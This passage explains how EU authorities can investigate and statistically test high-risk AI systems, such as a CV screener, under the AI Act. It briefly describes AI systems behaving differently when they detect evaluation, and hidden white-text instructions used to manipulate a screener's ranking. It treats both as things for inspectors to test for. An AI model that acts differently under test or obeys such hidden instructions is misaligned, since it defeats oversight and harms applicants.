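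During an on-site inspection, officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or records. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, calling in the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive. The judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach but may not demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary.

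Under Article 75a(6), the AI Office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and to keep all data and documents needed for the assessment. It could, for example, tell the developer of a CV screener not to delete old versions of the model or the scores they produced. National authorities have no such explicit power, so they would do better to take copies early.

"Access to" a system could mean anything from an account to the full parameters. Under Recital 33 of the amendment, the AI Office may not use a general power to avoid the conditions attached to a more specific one, so it probably cannot obtain source code under Article 75a(6) without meeting the two conditions in Article 74(13). Those conditions do not mention parameters, so the AI Office may have a clearer legal basis for accessing the model than national authorities do.

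The company under investigation also has a right to see the evidence against it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation on how this will work. Under the draft, companies would see the file only through outside advisers, which would make sense where the file contains the business secrets of a rival that complained or supplied information. The Commission planned to adopt the regulation by the end of 2026.

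### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when the AI Office sent information requests to model developers. On 1 September, the Commission announced that it had sent the requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), but it did not name the companies. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

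Not every company seems to have received the same questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. The article gives the figure of more than 30 companies only for the questions about copyright. Some of those companies had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had not answered earlier informal questions.

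Virkkunen added that the Commission had not contacted every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. A company's absence from the list would therefore not show that the Commission was satisfied with it.

The requests probably rest on Article 91 of the AI Act, because Article 75a covers AI systems rather than models. According to the European Commission's page *Article 91*, which includes the legal text, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Commission headed its letters "Simple request for information" but considers them less simple than the heading suggests. Companies have to answer, according to Euractiv, but the Commission must send a further request before it can fine a company that does not reply.

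The Commission's right to inspect general-purpose models is clearer than a national authority's right to inspect AI systems. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Virkkunen had told Parliament that access to models would be mandatory "where necessary" from August 2026, Agence Europe reported. The August requests were only for information, a first step that takes less effort and also helps the Commission decide which models to examine.

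### Trade secrets

A provider cannot refuse access on the ground that its data, code or model is a trade secret, though providers will often raise this objection. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets by requiring authorities to request only what is strictly necessary, keep it confidential, protect it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it.

A provider can therefore dispute how much material an authority requests. If a random sample of 5,000 CVs would show whether the training data contain enough women, a demand for all two million would be hard to justify. The security duty is also demanding, because an authority that stored the models of several competing vendors would be an attractive target for hackers. A small authority might be better off examining the material on the provider's own servers.

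Confidentiality still allows an authority to publish its findings. Article 17 of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires it to release information relevant to protecting users. The authority can report that the CV screener ranks women lower without revealing the parameters that cause this.

Stricter rules apply when a police, immigration or asylum authority has developed its own high-risk system. The technical documentation stays on that authority's premises, but inspectors with security clearance can demand immediate access or a copy. No other inspectors may see it. Market surveillance authorities that oversee these systems therefore need staff with both clearance and technical skills, which makes recruitment even harder.

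### Personal data

The CV screener's training data consist of people's CVs. Data protection law allows an authority to examine them if this is necessary for its legal task, so a provider cannot refuse simply by citing privacy. The authority must still limit the personal data it sees, for example by asking the provider to replace names with codes.

Anonymising the data can remove evidence that inspectors need, though. An applicant's first name or photograph may be the only sign of their sex in the file. If the provider removes it, an inspector cannot tell whether the data under-represent women. Where the law allows, the authority should ask the provider to record sex in a separate column before removing names and photographs.

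### Providers in other countries

If the provider is in another member state, the authority can ask its counterpart there for help under Article 22 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. The counterpart must investigate and supply the relevant information within 30 days, unless one of the grounds for refusal described above applies. The two authorities have to agree on a language for their correspondence. If they cannot, each writes in its own language and the recipient arranges the translation.

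Inspectors cannot enter a provider's offices outside the EU. The AI Act therefore requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who must keep the documentation available and provide access to logs that the provider controls. The representative may be a law firm or consultancy that has never had the training data or the model. If the provider refuses to send the data or model, the authority's main leverage is its power to keep the system off its national market.

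The Act does not require providers of other AI systems to appoint a representative. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires many ordinary products to have a responsible business in the EU, but AI systems are not on its list. An authority that wants documents about a foreign chatbot may therefore have nobody in the EU to ask, unless the chatbot's provider must also appoint a representative because it develops a general-purpose model.

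### Data that no longer exist

Providers must keep the technical documentation of a high-risk system for ten years after putting it on the market, but this duty does not cover the training data. They must have a data retention policy and can largely decide its terms. Data protection law also gives them reason to delete personal data they no longer need, such as the CVs of rejected applicants. When an authority asks for the training data, the provider may lawfully have only a description of them.

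Logs can be deleted sooner. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, in most cases at least six months. If an applicant spends seven months trying to get an explanation from the employer before she complains, the record of her ranking may already have been deleted.

Old versions of the model may be gone as well. The documentation must describe changes to the system, but the Act does not expressly require the provider to keep a working copy of each version. If the provider has overwritten the version that rejected the applicant, an inspector can examine only a later one, which may no longer have the fault.

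## Testing a machine-learning system

Suppose the provider has kept the version of the CV screener that rejected the applicant and gives the authority an account to run it on. A technical standard sets the test method and pass mark for a kettle, but none exists for the CV screener. The authority therefore has to choose the test cases, the measure and the margin of error itself, and each choice can change the result.

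### From a measurement to an estimate

To check a kettle's boil-dry protection, a laboratory switches the kettle on empty, at a set voltage, and compares the temperature with a limit. A second laboratory should get almost the same reading from another kettle of the same model. According to *Good Practice for Market Surveillance*, an authority needs a statistical sample only if it wants to describe a whole product category. National law may require a sealed second sample, which an independent laboratory can test if the manufacturer disputes the result.

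Testing the CV screener requires statistics, even though it is a single product. The authority gives it the CVs of qualified people, counts how many it shortlists, and uses the result to infer how it would treat other applicants.

The number of qualified applicants a CV screener finds depends on which CVs are in the test. If the screener finds 96% of qualified accountants but only 80% of qualified nurses, it would find 180 out of 200, or 90%, in a test with 125 qualified accountants and 75 qualified nurses. With 75 accountants and 125 nurses, it would find 172, or 86%. Both results are correct for the same software, so the percentage means little without a description of the jobs and applicants in the test.

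### Fixing the claim

The law sets no pass mark, so the easiest thing to test is the provider's own claim. Article 15(3) of the AI Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. For example, the CV screener's provider might declare there that the system shortlists 95% of qualified applicants.

The authority first has to turn this promise into something it can count. "Qualified" could mean that an applicant meets the requirements in the job advertisement, or that an experienced recruiter would invite them. Shortlisting also depends on who else applies. If an employer invites the top 20, an applicant who makes the list in a weak field may miss it in a strong one. To remove this effect, the authority could use the provider's default cut-off score or put every test CV into the same pool of competitors.

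The authority should also count how many unqualified applicants the screener shortlists, because a screener that shortlisted everybody would find every qualified applicant and still be useless.

The authority should write down the measure and the number of CVs before the first run. An inspector who keeps adding CVs until the result looks bad will fail some systems that perform as claimed.

### Finding test cases

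The provider's own test data are a poor choice, because the provider may have picked the version of the model that did best on them. Real applications from employers are typical of what the screener processes in practice, but employers rarely interview the people it rejects, so nobody knows how many of them were qualified. Invented CVs let the inspector control every detail, though they tend to be tidier than real ones. A sensible test would use real CVs to check the 95% claim and invented ones to measure the effect of changing a single detail, such as a name.

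To test the 95% claim, people have to decide who is qualified. Two recruiters could judge each CV separately, without seeing the screener's score, and a third could settle their disagreements.

Mistakes in the recruiters' labels can make a screener look less accurate than it is. Suppose ten of the 200 CVs labelled "qualified" are from unqualified people, and the screener rightly rejects all ten. If it finds 95% of the other 190, it shortlists about 180. The authority would then record 90%, even though the screener finds the promised 95% of qualified candidates. Before relying on such a result, the authority should ask the recruiters to recheck the 20 rejected CVs, mixed with shortlisted ones so that they cannot tell which were rejected.

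The CVs also need to be independent. An inspector who writes 20 CVs and makes ten variants of each has 200 files, but they provide much less information than CVs from 200 different people would. The usual correction is to divide the number of files by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variants of each CV and *r* measures how alike the results for those variants are, from 0 to 1. With ten variants and an *r* of 0.5, the 200 files provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

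### Running the test and computing the uncertainty

During the test run, the inspector records the version, the date, the settings, the job description and every input and output. The provider can also compute a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone with a stored copy of the model can later recompute the hash to check that the copy is unchanged.

The screener shortlists 180 of the 200 qualified applicants, or 90%. Another 200 CVs would have given a slightly different count, so the authority needs to know how far chance could have moved the figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for percentages, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

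[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of CVs and *p* is the share shortlisted. For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96, and over many tests about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

For 180 out of 200, the interval runs from about 85% to 93%. The promised 95% lies outside it, so chance in the selection of CVs is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The interval accounts only for that chance, not for recruiters' mistakes or an unusual mix of jobs, and a larger sample would not correct either problem.

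### Breaking the result down by group

Of the 200 applicants, 40 were over 55, and the screener shortlisted 36 of them. That is also 90%, but with so few people the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The interval includes the promised 95%, so the authority cannot conclude that the screener falls short of that rate for older applicants. It also cannot conclude that the screener meets the rate, because a true rate of 80% would fit the result too.

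To avoid an inconclusive result like this, the authority can work out the sample size in advance:

*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The promised rate is *p*₀, and *p*₁ is a lower rate that the authority would want to detect. The figure 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall if it exists. For a promise of 95%, the formula gives:

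| True rate in the group | Qualified CVs needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 53 |
| 90% | 185 |
| 92% | about 480 |

Even with 185 CVs, the authority would miss a fall to 90% in one test out of five. If only a fifth of applicants are over 55, a random sample would need about 925 qualified people to include 185 from that group, so the authority would need fewer CVs if it selected older applicants deliberately.

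Comparing two groups takes more CVs, because both percentages are uncertain. The authority needs about 435 qualified applicants of each sex to detect a difference between 95% for men and 90% for women with the same reliability.

Testing more groups increases the chance of a false failure. If the authority tests ten separate groups at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to fail even if the screener performs as promised for all of them. The authority can lower the permitted risk of a false failure to 0.5% per group, but it then needs about 300 CVs in each group instead of 185.

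Ten groups of 300 come to 3,000 CVs. If two recruiters each spend ten minutes on every CV, they need 1,000 hours in total, more than half of a full-time year. One person can count towards several groups, which reduces the work. Even so, an authority would do better to choose two or three groups in advance, based on complaints or gaps in the technical documentation.

A paired test avoids much of this labour. The inspector takes a CV, changes only the first name from Thomas to Anna, and submits both. Nobody has to judge who is qualified, since the two CVs list identical qualifications. Imagine that in 500 pairs the screener shortlists only Thomas 30 times and only Anna 12 times, and treats them alike in the other 458. McNemar's test uses just the pairs that differ:

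(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the name almost certainly affects the outcome. But the test detects only the effect of the detail the inspector changed. A screener that marks applicants down for career breaks could treat Thomas and Anna identically and still reject more women, because more women take parental leave.

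### Testing robustness and reporting the result

The inspector can also use pairs to test robustness, by saving the same CV in another file format, adding spelling mistakes or rewording a sentence, and counting how many decisions change. Article 15 also requires protection against manipulation, so the inspector should try adding an instruction to rank the applicant first, hidden as white text on a white background. Averages can hide these changes. If a new file format moved ten people onto the shortlist and ten others off it, the total shortlisted would still be 180, although 20 people had received a different result for no good reason.

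The test report should contain enough detail for the provider to repeat the test, including which cases the inspector excluded and why. Under the guide to good practice, the authority has to prove that the samples it tested fail. The company then has to show whether the fault is limited to those samples or affects the whole series. A software provider might argue that the fault was limited to one version or to one employer's settings.

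The guide also warns authorities never to tell a company that its product is compliant, because they have not assessed all of it. This matters even more for the CV screener, because a good result may no longer hold after its next update. A confidence interval cannot settle whether a bad result breaks the law.

### Systems that change, vary or recognise a test

The provider will update the screener several times during a 100-day test. Ideally, it keeps an unchanged copy of the version under test until the case ends. Otherwise, the inspector can submit the same 50 CVs every morning to detect updates. If an unchanged screener always gives the same CV the same score, a different score shows that the provider has updated it. The authority can then analyse the results from before and after the update separately, because pooled results would describe a version that no employer ever used.

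Some systems give different answers when they assess the same CV more than once. This is common when a screener is built on a large language model, which picks its words partly at random. Running 200 CVs five times each produces 1,000 answers but only 200 independent cases. The authority should calculate the share of runs in which the screener shortlists each CV, then average the 200 shares and compute the uncertainty from them.

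The test should also report how much results vary between runs. One screening system might shortlist the same 180 of 200 qualified people every time, while another shortlists each of the 200 in nine runs out of ten. Both average 90%, but the second rejects qualified people at random. A provider can often reduce the randomness for a test, which simplifies the calculations, but employers may not use that setting.

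A system may also behave differently under test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test, and a dishonest provider could treat the authority's account differently from an employer's. Language models can behave differently under test without anyone intending it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports more signs that the model is aware of evaluations. That finding does not concern hiring, and a model trained only to score CVs seems unlikely to develop such awareness. But a screener built on a general-purpose model could recognise the test from 500 suspiciously similar CVs.

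Using an undercover employer account and realistic CVs reduces the risk that the screener behaves differently during a test. As a stronger check, the authority can use the logs to find applications that the screener has already ranked for real employers. It then resubmits them through the test account to the same version of the system, with the same settings and competing applications. If the results differ by more than the system's normal variation, the provider needs to explain the difference.

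### What outside audits have found

Researchers have already tested hiring software with several of these methods. In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that infer an applicant's personality. They submitted job seekers' CVs in different forms and found that Crystal often gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text. An authority could repeat this test with a customer account and a few weeks of work. It would not need to know anyone's true personality, because a sound measure should not depend on the file format.

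Christo Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) had much deeper access when they audited pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants through online games. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, they inspected the source code with the company's cooperation and concluded that pymetrics did test its models against the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The company paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. A market surveillance authority would be more independent but could read the source code only as a last resort.

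The four-fifths rule is also fairly lenient. A screener that shortlisted 95% of qualified men and 90% of qualified women would pass easily, with a ratio of 0.95, although a large enough test would show that the gap was real.

Two larger studies tested language models rather than finished hiring products. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, 2024) matched more than 500 CVs under different names with more than 500 job descriptions. The three models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases and women's names in only 11%. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. The study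 estimated that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

The two studies' results for women differ, which is not surprising given that they used different models and tasks. An authority therefore cannot take a published result as evidence about the particular screener it is inspecting. It could run either study's design on that screener if its account allowed enough queries, but effects this small take many CVs to detect. Without pairing, the authority would need about 2,200 qualified people in each group to detect a gap between 95% and 93%.

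### The missing standards

The AI Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, a 2021 study of the Act's first draft, Mökander, Axente and colleagues asked for the draft's vague concepts to be turned into verifiable criteria. Legislators left most of that work to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI is still working on it.

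| Subject | Standard | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft out for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out for comment in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project opened in August 2026 |
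| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project opened in August 2026 |

The finished standard, EN 18286, is the least useful one for testing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for a provider's quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, its citation took effect on 14 October 2026. Since then, providers that follow the standard have had a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. An inspector can use it to help check that the CV screener's provider has a procedure for testing its models, but not to judge whether 90% is good enough.

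The standards that matter most for testing are the furthest behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry at the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project, two days after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. DIN gives the same date for the robustness project. The committee had earlier planned to cover both subjects in a single part of the series, so it may already have done some work on them.

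Even when finished, the accuracy standard may not set a minimum accuracy level. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the planned scope as terminology, requirements and guidance that apply to every sector. Because the standard is so general, it will probably explain how to measure and report accuracy but leave the provider to decide what percentage is acceptable.

The Commission's timetable was never very realistic. In May 2023, before legislators had agreed the final text of the Act, it asked for the standards by April 2025, and it later moved the deadline to August 2026. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* shows that the logging draft went out for comment 15 months late, and its *prEN 18282* shows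 that the cybersecurity draft was eight months late. The committee has 35 documents in development, according to Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's website on standards.

To publish standards faster, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on a draft if their national members approve it at the comment stage, under an exceptional measure described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition, so the first edition could contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. The European Commission still reviews a published standard before citing it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. For EN 18286, this took about three months.

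A standard on bias would influence which differences between men and women a provider may treat as acceptable, which is a more political decision than how thick a kettle's insulation should be. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the openness of the standards' development with the Commission in November.

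If the standards remain delayed, the Commission can instead write common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. In October 2026 it proposed clarifying the rules for using them and cutting the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. These proposals still need approval from Parliament and the Council, so they are unlikely to help much before December 2027.

### What an authority can use meanwhile

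The best available standard is the provider's own documentation, which gives the accuracy stated in the instructions and the thresholds the provider set for its own tests. If the instructions state 95% accuracy and the system achieves 90%, the provider has at least given misleading instructions. But a cautious provider could state 70% and pass every test. The authority would then have to argue that 70% is not an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It could support that argument by running the same CVs through competing products or by comparing the screener with human recruiters.

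*Good Practice for Market Surveillance* suggests using international or national standards where no harmonised standard exists. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for instance, covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort cases into classes. Following it could prevent disputes about an authority's test method, but it does not set a minimum score.

The guide also recommends that authorities agree on a common procedure, and that several of them assess the same product to see whether they reach comparable results. This would be particularly useful for AI. If five authorities each tested the same CV screener with their own CVs and got results ranging from 84% to 96%, they would learn how much the result depends on the tester, which no authority can find out alone.

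### Laboratories and tools

Few authorities will want to build a test from scratch, so Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, such bodies test products at the request of authorities and develop new methods of analysis. Article 84 also gives them the task of providing independent technical or scientific advice to authorities, the AI Board and the Commission.

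This could suit the CV screener well. One laboratory could collect several thousand CVs, have recruiters label them once, and then use the same set to run tests for authorities in 27 countries. It would have to keep the CVs secret and replace them regularly, because a provider that obtained them could train its model to pass the test. But Article 84 sets no deadline for designating a testing structure, and the Commission does not appear to have designated one yet.

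More recently, the European Commission (2026) announced in July that it would fund an EU evaluation capacity, due to start work in 2027, to support the AI Office. It also announced a platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, which the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre will build. Both are mainly about advanced AI and security, so they may be of little help to an inspector with a question about a recruitment tool.

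Since 2023, the EU and member states have also co-financed four testing and experimentation facilities, which help companies try out products before sale. They cover healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities, but none specialises in hiring. An authority could use their equipment and expertise to test a medical or agricultural system, though not at a facility that had already tested the same product for its provider.

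Some public bodies have begun to write their own testing tools. In 2025, the French data protection authority, CNIL, started PANAME, a project with the national cybersecurity agency and other partners to build software that checks whether a model has memorised personal data. The UK's AI Security Institute offers a free program, Inspect, for running and recording tests of language models. An authority could use Inspect to submit CVs to the start-up's screener and store the answers, but it would still have to supply the CVs and decide what counts as a failure.

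If the documents on a high-risk system do not show whether someone has broken fundamental-rights law, an equality body can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Under *Article 77*, the authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. That involvement could improve the test, because equality bodies know which comparisons matter in a discrimination case, but the test would also use up some of the authority's few testing days.

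### Supervising trials in the real world

Providers can also test a high-risk system on real people before they put it on the market, while the authority supervises. Article 60 of the AI Act covers these tests for systems listed in Annex III, and the European Parliament and Council extended it in 2026 to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices.

Before testing a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions, the provider must send the authority a plan. According to *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, in Springlex's unofficial copy of the law, the plan covers the trial's aims, method, location, population, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the trial counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A trial may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six.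 Outside law enforcement, participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

In a trial, an employer could interview a random sample of the applicants whom the CV screener would have rejected, and find out how many were suitable. Laboratory tests cannot show this. But applicants who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse.

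The authority has the most influence at the start. It can object to a plan that breaks the conditions, for example by failing to protect older or disabled participants, and can suggest recruiting enough participants to break the results down by sex and age. Article 60 does not clearly let it reject a plan only because the statistics are weak. Once the trial is running, Article 76 lets the authority suspend it, end it or order changes after a serious incident, or if it has other grounds to think the provider is not meeting the conditions. The authority must give its reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision. If the trial also runs in other member states, the authority must share those reasons with its counterparts there.

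The new Article 60a lets member states choose whether to allow trials of AI in cars, trains, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I. Those that do must adopt a framework and notify the Commission of it before using it. The authority responsible for the product supervises the trial instead of an AI authority. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, but it need not require that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because some actions, such as an emergency stop, cannot be undone.

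Articles 60 and 76 have applied since August 2026, but the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet, so it is unclear whether a provider who tests a CV screener on real applicants before December 2027 needs approval under Article 60. A careful provider might ask for approval anyway, since an approved plan and a recorded result would be useful evidence if an authority later tested the finished product.

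## Deciding whether a system presents a risk to safety or rights

A test may show that the CV screener finds 90% of qualified applicants instead of the promised 95%, or that it favours applicants named Thomas over those named Anna. The authority then has to decide what legal consequences follow. Product authorities across the EU share a method for grading the danger from a kettle that scalds people, but they have no such method for grading an unfair rejection.

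### What counts as a risk

The Market Surveillance Regulation defines risk as the probability that a hazard causes harm, combined with the severity of that harm. Almost every product carries some risk, so Article 3(19) treats a product as "presenting a risk" only if it can harm health, safety or another protected public interest beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose or foreseeable use. For example, a kettle does not exceed this threshold just because it holds boiling water, but it would if it spilled that water on someone pouring normally.

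A risk is serious if it requires rapid intervention, even when its effects are not immediate. Under Article 19(2), an authority cannot call a risk serious merely because a safer product exists. A fairer competing screener would therefore not in itself make this screener's risk serious.

Article 79(1) of the AI Act treats an AI system as a product presenting a risk if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*). Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to a court.

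The same "reasonable and acceptable" threshold applies, but it is hard to apply under discrimination law. If an employer treats an applicant worse because she is a woman, EU law accepts very few justifications, however small the difference. But an employer may use a neutral criterion that disadvantages women, such as an uninterrupted career, if it is a necessary means to a legitimate aim. So the authority needs to know both why the screener ranks women lower and by how much.

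### Three possible findings

**Non-compliance with a risk (Article 79).** If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must check the system against all the Act's requirements, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. It can order a correction under this article only if it finds a breach. For example, it could act on a finding that the screener's provider never examined its training data for bias, without having to quantify the harm to women.

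Non-compliance can also result from a flaw in the standard the provider followed. When an authority notifies other countries of a measure, it must state whether the cause was a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, a breach of the transparency rules or a shortcoming in a harmonised standard.

Article 83 covers formal non-compliance, such as a missing CE marking, a faulty declaration of conformity, a missing entry in the EU database or unavailable technical documentation. The authority does not have to show that the system presents a risk. Most providers can correct these mistakes quickly, though a provider with no technical documentation may never have done the work that the documentation should record.

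Article 82 covers AI systems that meet every requirement but still present a risk. For example, if most large employers in a region use the same compliant screener, an applicant whom it misjudges will be rejected almost everywhere, although no single employer has a defective system. According to SpringLex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024), the authority must consult the relevant rights body and can then require the provider to remove the risk. The Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Authorities will probably use this power rarely, because the provider can answer that it met every legal requirement.

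Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. A chatbot that discloses that it is a machine and then gives dangerous medical advice may break no rule in the AI Act, so neither Article 79 nor Article 82 gives an authority a clear basis for an order. Authorities have a clearer basis when a system breaks a rule but endangers nobody, because Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation requires them to act whenever a product does not conform, whether or not it presents a risk.

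### How product authorities grade a risk

The shared method comes from the guidelines for the Safety Gate alert system, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019). Newer Safety Gate rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, build on them. BAuA's *Safety Gate*, a summary by the German federal institute for occupational safety, describes three steps:

1. The inspector describes how the product could injure someone and how severe the injury would be.
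2. The inspector estimates how likely this is.
3. The inspector combines severity and probability into a risk level.

Severity has four levels. A level 1 injury needs first aid at most. Level 2 may mean a visit to an emergency department, with recovery within about six months. Level 3 normally means a hospital stay and lasting effects, and level 4 means death or serious permanent disability. The guidelines combine these levels with the probability of injury over the product's lifetime:

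| Probability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose a kettle's lid catch wears out in one kettle in ten. In one in five of those kettles, the lid falls open while someone is pouring, and one such spill in ten causes a burn that leaves lasting damage. The inspector multiplies 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/10 and gets a probability of 1 in 500. The burn is a level 3 injury, and at that probability the risk is serious.

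The inspector should then check how much the result depends on the guesses. If the catch wears out in only one kettle in a hundred, the probability falls to 1 in 5,000 and the risk falls from serious to high. The risk also falls to high if the catch fails as often as first assumed but the burns heal within six months. Some hazards appear only as a product ages. The European Commission's example is thin heating cords that become fragile after ten years and can set bedclothes on fire.

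### Trying the method on the CV screener

The first step works well initially. The hazard is a model that gives women lower scores, and the people at risk are qualified women who apply. In the scenario, the screener ranks Anna below the cut-off, so the recruiter never opens her CV and she loses the chance of an interview.

The inspector then has to choose one of four severity levels, all of which describe injuries. The European Commission's guidance on the meaning of risk takes its definition of harm from toy safety law. That definition covers physical injury and damage to health, property or the environment. Anna's rejection did not physically injure her, so it is level 1 at most. A wrongly refused asylum claim is also level 1 at most until someone is hurt because of it.

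The probability of harm can be measured, but there is no agreement on what to count. In the paired test, the screener shortlisted only Thomas in 30 of 500 pairs, so a woman has roughly a 6% chance per application of losing a place that a man with the same CV would get. If she applies to 20 employers that use the screener, and the applications are independent, the chance of this happening at least once is 71%. If 10,000 women apply through the system in a year, it happens about 600 times.

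With a 6% probability, the table gives a medium risk for level 1 and a serious risk for level 2. At 71%, it gives a high risk even for level 1. The grade therefore depends almost entirely on two choices that the guidelines do not settle for rights:

| Step | Kettle | CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and scenario | Lid opens, water scalds the user | Low score, recruiter never sees the CV |
| Severity | Four medical levels | No agreed scale |
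| Probability | Over the product's lifetime | Measurable, but no agreed unit |
| Risk level | Agreed table | No agreed table |

The provider may also argue that recruiters will catch the screener's mistakes. Product law does take precautions into account. A cleaner containing sodium hydroxide can blind someone, but this is much less likely if people wear protective glasses. A recruiter protects Anna only by looking at the applicants near the bottom of the ranking, and the authority could check the logs to see whether recruiters do this.

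*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts. The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, but FRA warns that the people overseeing a system may trust its output too much.

Authorities could agree on their own scale for rights. The 2019 guidelines already cover some security and environmental risks, and under the newer rules on EUR-Lex, the criteria for other public interests may differ from those for health and safety. The newer rules also give a special role to the administrative cooperation groups, where national authorities for one type of product meet. The scale could rank harms by how long they last, whether they can be reversed, what the person loses and how many people they affect, which would put a missed interview well below a wrongful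 deportation.

Until such a scale exists, two authorities could grade the same screener differently and both give good reasons. They can still act against ordinary breaches, because Article 79 does not require a grade. But they need a grade to show that a risk is serious, and having one would help them justify a severe measure or an order against a compliant system.

### Disputes over classification

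A provider may also argue that the high-risk requirements do not apply to its product, perhaps because the product is not an AI system. Some of FRA's interviewees were unsure which systems the Act's definition covers. A CV-screening tool, for example, might use logistic regression, a decades-old method that weights each feature of a CV and converts the total into a probability. FRA wants authorities to interpret the definition broadly because its earlier research found that such simple systems can also discriminate.

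More disputes will probably concern the exemption in Article 6(3). An Annex III system can qualify if it does any one of four things without posing a significant risk:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier decisions, without replacing human review
- prepares for a human assessment

The CV screener cannot qualify, because it profiles applicants. A harder case is a tool that only sorts applications into "complete" and "incomplete". Its provider could call this preparatory in its written assessment. But if the tool wrongly marks foreign diplomas as missing, and recruiters never open the "incomplete" folder, its sorting determines who can get an interview. FRA gives a similar example from asylum procedures. A system that analyses an applicant's language might only prepare for a decision on their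 country of origin, but if nobody corrects an error, the applicant may lose protection.

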